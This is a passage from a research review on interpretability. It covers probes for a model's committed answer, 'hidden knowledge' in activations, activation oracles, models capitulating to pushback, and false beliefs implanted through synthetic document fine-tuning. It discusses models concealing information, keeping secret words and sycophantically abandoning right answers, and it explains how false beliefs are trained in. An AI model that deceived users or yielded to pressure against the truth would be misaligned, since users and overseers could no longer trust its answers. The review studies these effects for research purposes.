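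On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the probe for the final answer picked the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it was not merely detecting the correct answer. Early readings on MMLU can evidently reflect the answer the model will eventually give, and not only its next word or the correct answer.

The cause of the reversal is unknown, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all differed between the two experiments. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but the probes for the next name failed to train properly on the synthetic puzzles. As in Kudo's arithmetic, the final answer to the puzzles was unreadable at the start of the trace and still at chance halfway through, so there may have been no settled answer to find at the positions they tested. The objection describes an error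 that probing studies can make, but it doesn't show that Boppana and colleagues made it.

Their causal tests were inconclusive. Steering failed a basic check because it could not change the answer even where it should have. In an exploratory test on the synthetic puzzles, the researchers replaced the activation before one candidate's name with an activation from before another's. The model then wrote the second candidate's name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. This suggests that changing which candidate a model names need not change its conclusion, although the researchers had not decided in advance how small a difference would count as no effect.

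### What a claim of early commitment needs

A researcher who claims that the model in the planet example had settled on Jupiter by step 2 should use a probe that predicts the model's own final answer. The test should include questions the model gets wrong, as the Qwen3-8B experiment did. If the model answers every question correctly, the test can't distinguish a probe for the model's decision from a probe for the correct answer.

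At the same positions, the researcher should train a second probe for the next planet the model will name, and give each probe its own baseline. The probe for the final answer has to succeed even where the model names Saturn next. The text baseline should include a monitor that is allowed to solve the question. Before claiming that the model had not yet settled on an answer, the researcher should add a weak artificial signal and confirm that the probe can detect it.

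The definition of a settled answer also requires testing the model's behaviour. If the answer is settled at step 2, forcing the model to answer there or at any later step should give Jupiter. But this tests only one trace, and the model might have reasoned differently from the same point. A stronger test would restart the model from the end of step 2 many times and let it finish. If all 20 runs ended with Jupiter, the claim would be well supported, whereas 14 out of 20 would mean that the answer was likely but still open. These runs take a lot of compute for the largest models, which is one reason Boppana and colleagues turned to probes.

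To claim that the activations at step 2 help determine the answer, a researcher would have to change those activations, leave the final answer's tokens alone, and record the effect on the next name and the conclusion. Neither Cox nor Han did all three in their steering experiments.

Even if the answer passes all these tests, measuring how firmly the model is committed to it requires another experiment. The researcher could insert a false statement after step 2, for example that Saturn turns once every nine hours, and see whether the model still answers Jupiter.

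## Knowledge that the stated answer does not show

When Qwen3-8B got an MMLU question wrong, the probe that Han and colleagues had trained to predict its final answer usually predicted the same wrong answer. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained some probes to predict the model's answer and others to find the right one, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The probes for the right answer were consistently more accurate than the models' own answers, and the probes for the model's answer often predicted it more than 90% of the time.

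Researchers call this kind of mismatch hidden knowledge. There are less dramatic explanations for it than the one the name suggests, in which the model privately holds one answer and states another.

### Ranking the candidates

In 2023 Burns and colleagues found truth directions in activations without using labels. They searched for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite values. Any other property that flips between a statement and its negation could also meet that requirement. In the same year Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to detect false statements. Orgad and colleagues later read activations at the exact words of an answer and reported that models sometimes encode the right answer while writing a wrong one.

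Most of this work judged one statement at a time. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, object that a probe could do this by detecting the model's uncertainty, and that recognising a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one. They therefore measure knowledge by how well a score ranks many candidate answers to the same question:

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs).

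A score is external if it uses only the probabilities of the model's output tokens, and internal if it can also use the activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

Suppose the bridge in the earlier example opened in 1932, and the candidate answers are 1932, 1934 and 1928. P(True) is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether a candidate is correct.

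| Candidate | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 (right) | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 1934 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 1928 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| K | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The model would usually write 1934. Both external scores rank 1932 above 1928 but below 1934, while the probe ranks 1932 above both other years. If a better wording of the question raised P(True) for 1932 to 0.80, that external score would also have a K of 1, and the knowledge would no longer count as hidden.

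Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions that asked for a spouse, a manufacturer, a record label or an author. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used a language model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The external scores were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations when it was given the question and a candidate answer together. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, with one right and one wrong answer per question.

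The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four types of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score (57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama). These percentages are relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% under a stricter test that also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 0.01.

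One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses", the dataset's answer. P(True) was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe's score was highest for "Volvo Buses", at 0.465, compared with 0.080 for "Volvo" and 0.065 for "BMW Group", so K was 1.

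However, K depends only on the order of the scores, so what Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge can be a rather weak preference. The probe scored "Volvo" barely above "BMW Group", and it gave even its top candidate less than a 50% chance of being right.

The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study tested only three. None of the three was trained, whereas the probe was trained on labelled answers to other questions. I think the results are good evidence that these activations contain more information about the right answer than the usual output scores show, but a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

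Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the samples. Much of the knowledge the probe detected was therefore of little practical use, because the model so rarely generated the right answer.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a simpler task in which the model only answers YES or NO to whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The 600 valid conclusions came from 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics. Another 600 trials used the same conclusions with one change of meaning. In 527 of these, the change reversed the conclusion from positive to negative or vice versa.

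Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so exactly half of its answers were right. A linear probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. The researchers trained the probe on 29 of the logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure.

They then checked whether the same information was available without a probe. The model's margin is

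m = logit of YES − logit of NO,

and a model that has to choose one of the two words answers YES whenever m is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 2 and 1. The model answers YES four times and is right twice, although its margins rank the conclusions perfectly. With a threshold of 3 instead of zero, all four answers would be right.

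Something close to this happened in Qwen3-0.6B. All 1,200 margins were above zero, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above it, yet they still tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.887). Fitting one new threshold, again on 29 structures at a time, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

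Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, mainly by shifting the margins. The mean margin fell to almost exactly zero, while the order of the margins stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.79). Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, which a new threshold could not have achieved.

It's less clear that the model had judged the logic. Without the premises, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 on the full trials. Many of the altered conclusions evidently looked odd on their own, especially those with an added or missing "not". Better evidence that the model judged the logic comes from changes that swapped the roles of two things in a sentence, such as which acted on the other. The probe scored 0.592 on these without the premises and 0.915 with them.

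### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Comparing the probe with the margin shows where the information is lost. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases in which a model's stated answers say nothing about the truth:

| | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe | What would recover the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
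| Absent | Low | Low | Neither |

"Concealed" means that the activations contain a verdict that the margin does not reflect. It does not imply that the model is hiding anything on purpose. "Absent" means that a linear probe finds nothing more than the margin does, although the activations could still contain the information in another form.

One task tested whether the comparison can detect when the model lacks knowledge. An ant followed a list of moves on a grid, and the model judged whether a stated final position was correct. Each wrong position was the right one for some other path, so the position alone did not reveal whether it was correct. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time.

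| | Stated answers | Margin | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 0.6B model | All YES | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Logic, 4B model | 93.2% right | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Logic, 8B model | 84.8% right | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Grid, 2–3 moves, 0.6B model | All YES | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Grid, 4–6 moves, 0.6B model | All YES | 0.538 | 0.581 |

The 0.6B model's failure on logic was mostly miscalibration. A small part was concealment, which almost disappeared in the larger models. The verdict was essentially absent on the longer paths. The shorter paths came closest to concealment, but the probe's reading was weak there, so the study contains no clear case of a strong verdict that does not show up in the margin at all.

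The 8B model did worse than the 4B model because it wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies. When forced to choose one, it was right 94.3% of the time. Another failure fits none of the three cases. When the prompt replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin reached an AUROC as low as 0.03, meaning its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. The output still contained the verdict, but the model had attached it to the wrong letter.

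Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Their own task supports this, but a misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the candidates, and adding the same amount to every score would not change that order. The gap on factual questions looks more like concealment, or a failure to ask the question in the right way.

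### What the visible answer gives away

A probe that reads a model's own written answer may detect little more than how the answer looks. Villuri and colleagues found this when they asked models to write the logical conclusions themselves. They compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For a 4-billion-parameter model, with two strong language models as judges, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. Under a more lenient standard of correctness, the scores were 0.970 and 0.837. The models' failures tended to be fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot without activations.

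The labels can also cause problems. Scoring answers by their overlap with expected keywords counted 15.7% as correct, compared with 5.5% under the judges' strict standard. Keyword overlap depends partly on the form of an answer, so a probe that had learned only about form could still predict those labels, even on logical structures it had not seen in training.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, found a related shortcut for short factual answers. They trained probes to detect false answers in 12 models, then stopped later tokens from attending to the key words of the question. Some of the probes' predictions changed. Those that did not also stayed nearly the same when the researchers removed the question and gave the model only its answer. These cases tended to involve less well-known subjects, on which the models were less accurate. For rarer facts, then,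 a probe may be detecting whether an answer looks like a typical mistake rather than whether it fits the question.

Another model's activations make a stronger baseline than visible features. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one model's activations to predict whether a different model would answer correctly. These probes mostly did as well as probes on the answering model's own activations, because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes on a model's own activations did about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics. The signal specific to one model was small, as in Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models.

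### Putting activations into words

Instead of training a new probe for each question, one can train a language model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) call such a model an activation oracle. It is usually a further-trained copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and after its second layer an activation v from the studied model is added to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

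h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. The oracle learns from about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting words just before or after the activations.

In one test, the studied models hinted at a secret word that they had learned never to say and that did not appear in the prompt. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

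But an oracle can also answer by reconstructing the text around an activation, a shortcut known as text inversion, or by using its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two older methods for describing activations on questions such as which currency a country uses. An ordinary copy of the model, given only the text, did as well or better on average. They then trained a model on invented facts about invented people, and the describing models recovered none of these facts from its activations. In the reverse experiment, only the describing model was trained on the invented facts, and it often reported them when given activations from a model that had not been trained on them.

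In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) controlled directly for text inversion by using 54 short phrases that a model had written both when a problem was complete and when it lacked a necessary fact. Because the words were identical, the oracle could distinguish the two situations only from the activations, and it gave the same verdict for both in 53 of the 54 cases. On politically censored topics, a model given only the transcript did about as well as the oracle.

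Activation oracles can also have a misplaced threshold. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" regardless of the question. On one test for sycophancy, where a model adjusts its answer to please the user, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50 but the AUROC of its yes–no margin was 0.83. Moving the threshold would not fix every poor result. Jakkli and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.60 on their own sycophancy test, and AUROC does not depend on where the threshold is set.

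An oracle's failure to find knowledge in a model is also weak evidence that the model lacks it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), oracles built on top of a secret-keeping model rarely recovered that model's secret word.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced a newer method, the natural language autoencoder, which trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Qwen3-8B guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. It was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so its answers from the text did not show all the information in its activations. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, could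 infer this information from the text alone, and was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either source. The descriptions can also mislead. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that further training made them more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details.

The test closest to measuring commitment strength gave a negative result. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked whether an edit to a prompt would change what a model does. None of the three activation-based tools they tried improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done under other conditions.

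### What a mismatch can mean

A mismatch between activations and answers may also come from how the question was asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* without reading activations. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33% when asked ordinary questions. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that models could not recall directly.

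The definitions widen this gap. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded with at least one type of prompt, but as recalled only if it succeeded on four differently worded questions, two of which reversed the fact. Even so, the right context brings out many facts that a plain question does not. Calderon and colleagues suggest that it may also bring out some knowledge that seems accessible only through activations.

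Models can also fail to use facts that they state correctly when asked directly. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a Claude model chose between two candidates. Two separate questions tested whether it knew the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that fitted the right one. In 61% of its errors, it had answered both questions correctly.

None of these explanations requires an intention to deceive. Qwen3-0.6B was biased towards YES before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so it did not acquire the bias by learning to please users. Even a clear case of concealment would show only that information in the activations failed to reach the output. To show intent, a researcher would need evidence that the model withholds an answer selectively, such as giving the right answer when nothing is at stake and a wrong one when the truth would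 put it at a disadvantage.

A mismatch doesn't measure firmness either. Four worked examples were enough to make about half of Qwen3-0.6B's answers NO, even though without them it answered YES 1,200 times in a row. In the bridge example, the probe's reading of 1932 does not show how firmly the model would keep to 1934 if a user objected.

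## Beliefs under pushback, persuasion and retraining

The most direct way to find out how firmly a model holds an answer is to challenge it. A researcher asks a question, objects to the answer and asks again. The flip rate is the share of right first answers that turn wrong after the objection:

k = P(second answer wrong | first answer right).

Researchers need a separate count for changes towards the truth, the correction rate:

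c = P(second answer right | first answer wrong).

In the bridge example, a model that changes its answer from 1932 to 1934 under pressure has capitulated if the bridge opened in 1932, but has corrected itself if it opened in 1934. Counting every change of answer would therefore mix capitulation with correction.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) combines the two rates in a break-even rule. If a is a model's accuracy before the challenge, pushback changes it by

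Δ = (1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive only when a is below c / (c + k). On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 85.9% and a break-even point of 93.2%, so pushback helped it on average. OLMo-2 7B started at 76.6%, just above its break-even point of 74.2%, and lost an estimated 1.2 points, although the margin of error includes a small gain.

Smaller models can do much worse. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on trivia questions with four scripted objections. The models replaced right answers with wrong ones 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, respectively, but corrected wrong answers only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a model that abandons a wrong answer can still choose another wrong one. Still, by the break-even rule, these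 objections would raise accuracy only for a model that started below about 25%, and both models answered roughly half of the original pool of questions correctly.

Aamir and Bin Adil also counted a third outcome, in which the model withdraws its answer without giving another. Llama did this in 8.2% of cases and Qwen in 1.4%. Aamir and Bin Adil used another language model to judge the final answers, because a reply such as "it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the right answer but rejects it. Simple text matching would have underestimated capitulation by about 18 points for Qwen and 24 for Llama.

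Which of the two models looked firmer also depended on the objection. Qwen flipped 49.7% of the time when asked "Are you sure?" and 37.7% of the time when the user said the answer was upsetting. Llama flipped 37.8% and 52.4% of the time, respectively.

### How much pressure it takes

A dose-response measure varies the strength of the pressure and records how the answer responds. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, did this with 12 health claims, which four models rated on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Each model then saw a counter-claim. The authority of its source, a, ranged from 1 for an anonymous Reddit user to 4 for the World Health Organization, and the quality of the evidence, e, from 1 for a small pilot study to 4 for a large randomised trial. They define trust elasticity as

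TE = (points moved towards the counter-claim) / (a × e).

A one-point move counts as 1 under the weakest pressure and 1/16 under the strongest, so a high score means the model moves easily.

All four models had low average scores on clearly false claims, from 0.02 to 0.26. They moved more on claims that exaggerated a real effect or stated a reasonable view in absolute terms. Moderating an absolute claim may well be an improvement, so trust elasticity, like a count of changed answers, does not distinguish giving in to pressure from correcting a mistake.

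Pressure can also weaken an answer without changing it. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, propose a targeted persuasion score to capture this. In its simplest form, it is

P(target answer | context and question) − P(target answer | question alone).

If an objection raises the probability of 1934 from 0.10 to 0.40 while 1932 remains the most likely answer, the change does not count as a flip, but the score is 0.30. Other versions of the score give partial credit for movement to answers close to the target.

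### Which answers change

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, looked for signs that an answer would later change. They had seven models write arguments for the wrong options on MMLU questions. Each model then answered the same questions in a new session and, when it was right, saw one of its own arguments for a wrong option. The prompt did not mention the argument's author or a user who disagreed, which removed most of the social pressure. The flip rate ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and was 23.4% for GPT-5.1.

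First answers that models later changed were longer and contained more hedging than those they kept. These are correlations, and difficult questions could cause both the hedging and the changes. A model's reluctance to argue for a wrong answer did not reliably predict how firmly it held its own. Llama-3.1-8B refused 41.3% of the requests to write such arguments, a larger share than any other model, yet it almost always gave in to the arguments it did write. Arguments that failed were, if anything, worded more confidently than those that succeeded.

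Lengthening the argument from one sentence to ten raised the flip rate by about 10 points for two Qwen models and changed it by less than 4 points for the other five. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself raised the rate for all seven, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B.

In a further test, the models read one another's arguments. The identity of the challenged model explained 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, and the identity of the model that wrote the argument explained 12.0%. Flip rates also varied by subject, averaging 20.9% for elementary mathematics and 80.8% for moral disputes. A probe could therefore seem to predict flips across a mixed set of answers when it was only detecting the subject or, if the answers came from several models, which model gave them.

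Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so a low flip rate in their study could mean that a model evaluates arguments well or that it ignores them.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested whether repeated arguments would change six models' answers to yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech. Each model answered a question and then read up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each message, the researchers checked the model's answer with a separate question that they left out of the conversation. In one version of the experiment, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. Of the answers that changed in that version, 61.8% did so after the first message. The share was 82.5% for Llama 3.2-3B and 19.4% for GPT-4o-mini.

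The table compares the models' confidence before any persuasion for answers that changed after the first message and answers that never changed.

| Mean initial confidence (0–5) | Changed after first message | Never changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.20 | 4.56 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 4.22 | 4.55 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.57 | 4.91 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.36 | 3.96 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 4.01 | 2.85 |

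In four models, the resistant answers began with higher confidence, as expected. The reverse was true in Llama 3.2-3B and, by a wide margin, in Qwen 2.5-7B, where the answers that flipped later also began with higher confidence (3.59 to 3.99) than those the model kept. This reversal is a real example of the pattern in models A and B, where lower confidence goes with greater resistance. However, the averages mix three kinds of question. Qwen 2.5-7B resisted persuasion on about 53% of the general-knowledge questions and only 5% of those about hate speech, so the reversal may partly reflect higher confidence ratings on some kinds of question than on others.

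Asking for a confidence rating also lowered average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question type, although Mistral 7B became much more resistant on general-knowledge and medical questions. Reading activations would avoid this side effect because it adds nothing to the conversation.

### Whether activations help to predict a flip

Qi and Lerman linked persuadability to what they call internal uncertainty, which they calculated from output token probabilities, not hidden activations. They used H, the entropy of the model's probabilities over the seven ratings, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means an even spread. They derived two measures from H. The first was the gap between the model's stated confidence C and its internal certainty, C − (1 − H). The second was the size of the change in H when the model read the counter-claim.

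In Qwen3.5-9B, the confidence gap had a correlation of 0.18 with the size of trust elasticity, and the change in H had no clear relationship with it. In Llama-3.3-70B, the change in H had a correlation of 0.19, and the confidence gap had no clear relationship. Each correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variance. The change in H also can't be used as a forecast, because it can't be computed until the model has read the counter-claim.

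*Room to Reconsider* tries to predict whether a model will abandon its answer before the answer is challenged. The probability the model gave its first answer was a strong predictor, but Qwen3-4B still abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%, and OLMo-2 7B abandoned 12.8%. The study therefore combined this probability with a probe on activations from the first turn, to test whether the activations improved the prediction. The paper concludes that capitulation is partly predictable.

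Aamir and Bin Adil ran the most carefully controlled search for a direction that predicts capitulation, and they found nothing usable. They recorded the residual stream at every layer after the model read the objection, just before it gave its second answer. For each question where the model changed its answer after some objections but not others, they subtracted the mean activation when it kept its answer from the mean when it changed it. They then averaged these differences over 48 questions for Qwen and 40 for Llama. Comparing responses to the same question kept the topic out of the direction.

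Next they tested the direction on questions they had not used to compute it, because the four conversations about each question are nearly identical. They also repeated the analysis 20 times with shuffled labels to see what scores chance alone would produce. As a positive control, they ran the same analysis on prompts with and without an objection, which certainly differed. They decided in advance to count the direction as usable only if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and clearly above the shuffled results.

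A pilot with 52 of Qwen's responses shows why they needed these checks. The direction scored 0.81 on the data used to compute it but 0.53 on new questions. Each activation vector has 1,536 numbers, so with 52 examples it is easy to find a direction that separates almost any two groups.

| AUROC, full data | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions used to compute the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
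| New questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Upper limit expected from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control, new questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Matching by question tests which objections succeed against an answer, so it can't show which answers are weakly held. An analysis that pooled the questions could have detected weakly held answers, but it did little better, with scores of 0.563 for Qwen and 0.583 for Llama.

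This is good evidence against a strong linear signal at that position in these two models. The positive control's perfect score is only partly reassuring, because prompts with an objection are also longer and formatted differently. A better check would be to add a faint artificial signal, as Han and colleagues did in their study of final answers. Aamir and Bin Adil estimate that a direction with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 would have stood out from the shuffled results, so they could have missed a weaker signal. A signal might also be found in larger models, in attention heads or with nonlinear probes. They did not try steering with the direction because it failed their test.

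### Beliefs implanted by retraining

Further training puts pressure on a belief by changing the model itself. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning to give models false beliefs, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model wrote about 40,000 documents based on a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. These included news articles, textbooks and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers then trained the target model on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The main experiments implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B.

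Varying the number of training documents shows how much retraining it takes to instil a false belief. The belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more. The probability that the original model assigned to the false claim in a multiple-choice question predicted well how effective the training would be, explaining close to 60% of the variance on most tests. Asking the model how plausible the claim was gave a weaker prediction. A measurement taken before retraining can therefore predict how strongly a belief will resist it, although this one used output probabilities rather than activations.

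Slocum and colleagues tested the depth of each implanted belief in three ways:

- **Generality:** they gave the model tasks that depended on the claim only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** they told the model that its training had included something false and asked what it really believed, had it criticise a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
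- **Internal representations:** they used probes to find out whether the activations for the claim resembled those for true statements.

Most beliefs implanted with documents passed the behavioural tests, but the most absurd ones did not. Longer reasoning made little difference, and the models rarely changed their position partway through a reasoning trace. Beliefs implanted by a persuasive system prompt also influenced indirect tasks, but the models often abandoned them when challenged. Some beliefs depended on the situation. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

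The researchers trained the ordinary truth probe on the edited model's activations for 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers. On the implanted claims, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false. It had learned how the model represents statements it treats as true, and the training had made the false claim one of those statements, so this result does not mean that the probe was faulty.

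The probe also classified most of the false claims from a system prompt as true, although the models often dropped these claims under pressure. The probe can therefore indicate what a model currently treats as true without showing how firmly the model holds it.

Slocum and colleagues used the adversarial probes to test whether any single direction can distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false and 20 true facts and added 20 topics on which it had no extra training. They then trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics, with correct labels for the implanted facts, and tested it on the remaining topic. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

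A probe that flags an implanted claim as false may be detecting traces of the training documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, rather than hidden disbelief. The 20 true implanted facts partly control for this, since a probe that only recognised synthetic training would misclassify them as false. When those facts were left out of its training data, the probe detected the false claims about earlier events more easily.

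The least plausible claims were detectable and also the least robust under challenge, so adversarial probes might partly indicate how firmly a model holds a claim. But a claim's plausibility could explain both results, and the study did not compare probe scores with resistance among equally plausible claims.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A truth direction can also reverse without any training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" after factual questions. If φ(q, r) is its score for answer r to question q before the sigmoid, with higher scores meaning "more factual", the margin is

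Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)],

added up over the questions. A negative margin means that the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

In the simplest experiment, the user says that today is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of each real answer. After two examples, the margin for new science questions was negative. A direction for ethics that Lampinen and colleagues found in the same way also reversed. The model's answers changed too, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe may have learned which answer was appropriate in the conversation, since in ordinary conversations this matches the true answer.

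To rule this out, the researchers retrained the probe with opposite-day examples labelled by their real truth value. They then replayed two conversations in Gemma's context, one about whether the model is conscious and one about the spiritual power of chakras. In both conversations, the margin stayed positive for general facts but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while accuracy on general facts was still 95.0%. The chakra conversation is the clearer case, because the answers to questions about a model's consciousness are disputed.

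The model's belief may have changed, since its answers and the improved probe reversed together, but the reversal was easily undone. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies brought the margin much of the way back.

Lampinen and colleagues prefer the explanation that the model had taken on a different role. Conversations written by another model had much the same effect as one Gemma had taken part in, while stories clearly presented as fiction had much less effect. This suggests that the effect depends on whether the context puts the model in the role of a speaker who holds the view.

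The probe may also have stopped measuring what it measured before. That is the best explanation for the original probe's results on opposite day, but it is less convincing for the improved probe, which still classified general facts correctly. A steering experiment shows that this kind of change can happen. With no earlier conversation, steering along another direction, at the token before the answer, made the model more likely to answer "Yes". The same steering made "No" more likely after the chakra conversation, but still made "Yes" more likely after the conversation about consciousness.

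The chakra results are best explained by the model playing a role, although a role and a belief may be hard to tell apart during the conversation. The tests that Slocum and colleagues used on implanted facts could help. If the model had adopted a belief about chakras, the belief should influence a practical task that does not mention them and survive a debate in which the model is no longer playing the role. A truth probe alone cannot tell the two apart, because it can give the same reading for a belief that survives four turns of argument and a role that ends with the next message.

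## Values, preferences and character traits

Values are harder to test than beliefs because no answer key shows which values a model holds. Suppose a user asks a model to write up a friend's breakup for a newsletter. The model's activations may show that the request concerns privacy. The model may also prefer protecting the friend's privacy to writing a livelier story when either would complete the task and satisfy the user. And it may keep protecting her privacy when that means failing the task or refusing an insistent user. Recognising a value, preferring an outcome and keeping that preference despite such consequences are different things, and only the last shows how firmly the model is committed.

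Recognition of a value is the easiest to find. In *BACH-V* (2026), probes for particular values scored higher on texts about their own value than on texts about others, whether the texts explained the value, described events or reasoned about a decision. But recognising a value doesn't imply preferring it, since even a model that betrays a confidence on purpose has to recognise that something is private.

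### Preference strength from paired choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, inferred preferences from forced choices. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and the model had to reply "A" or "B". By asking repeatedly and in both orders, they obtained a probability for each pair. They then fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². If the utilities of x and y are independent and normally distributed,

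P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

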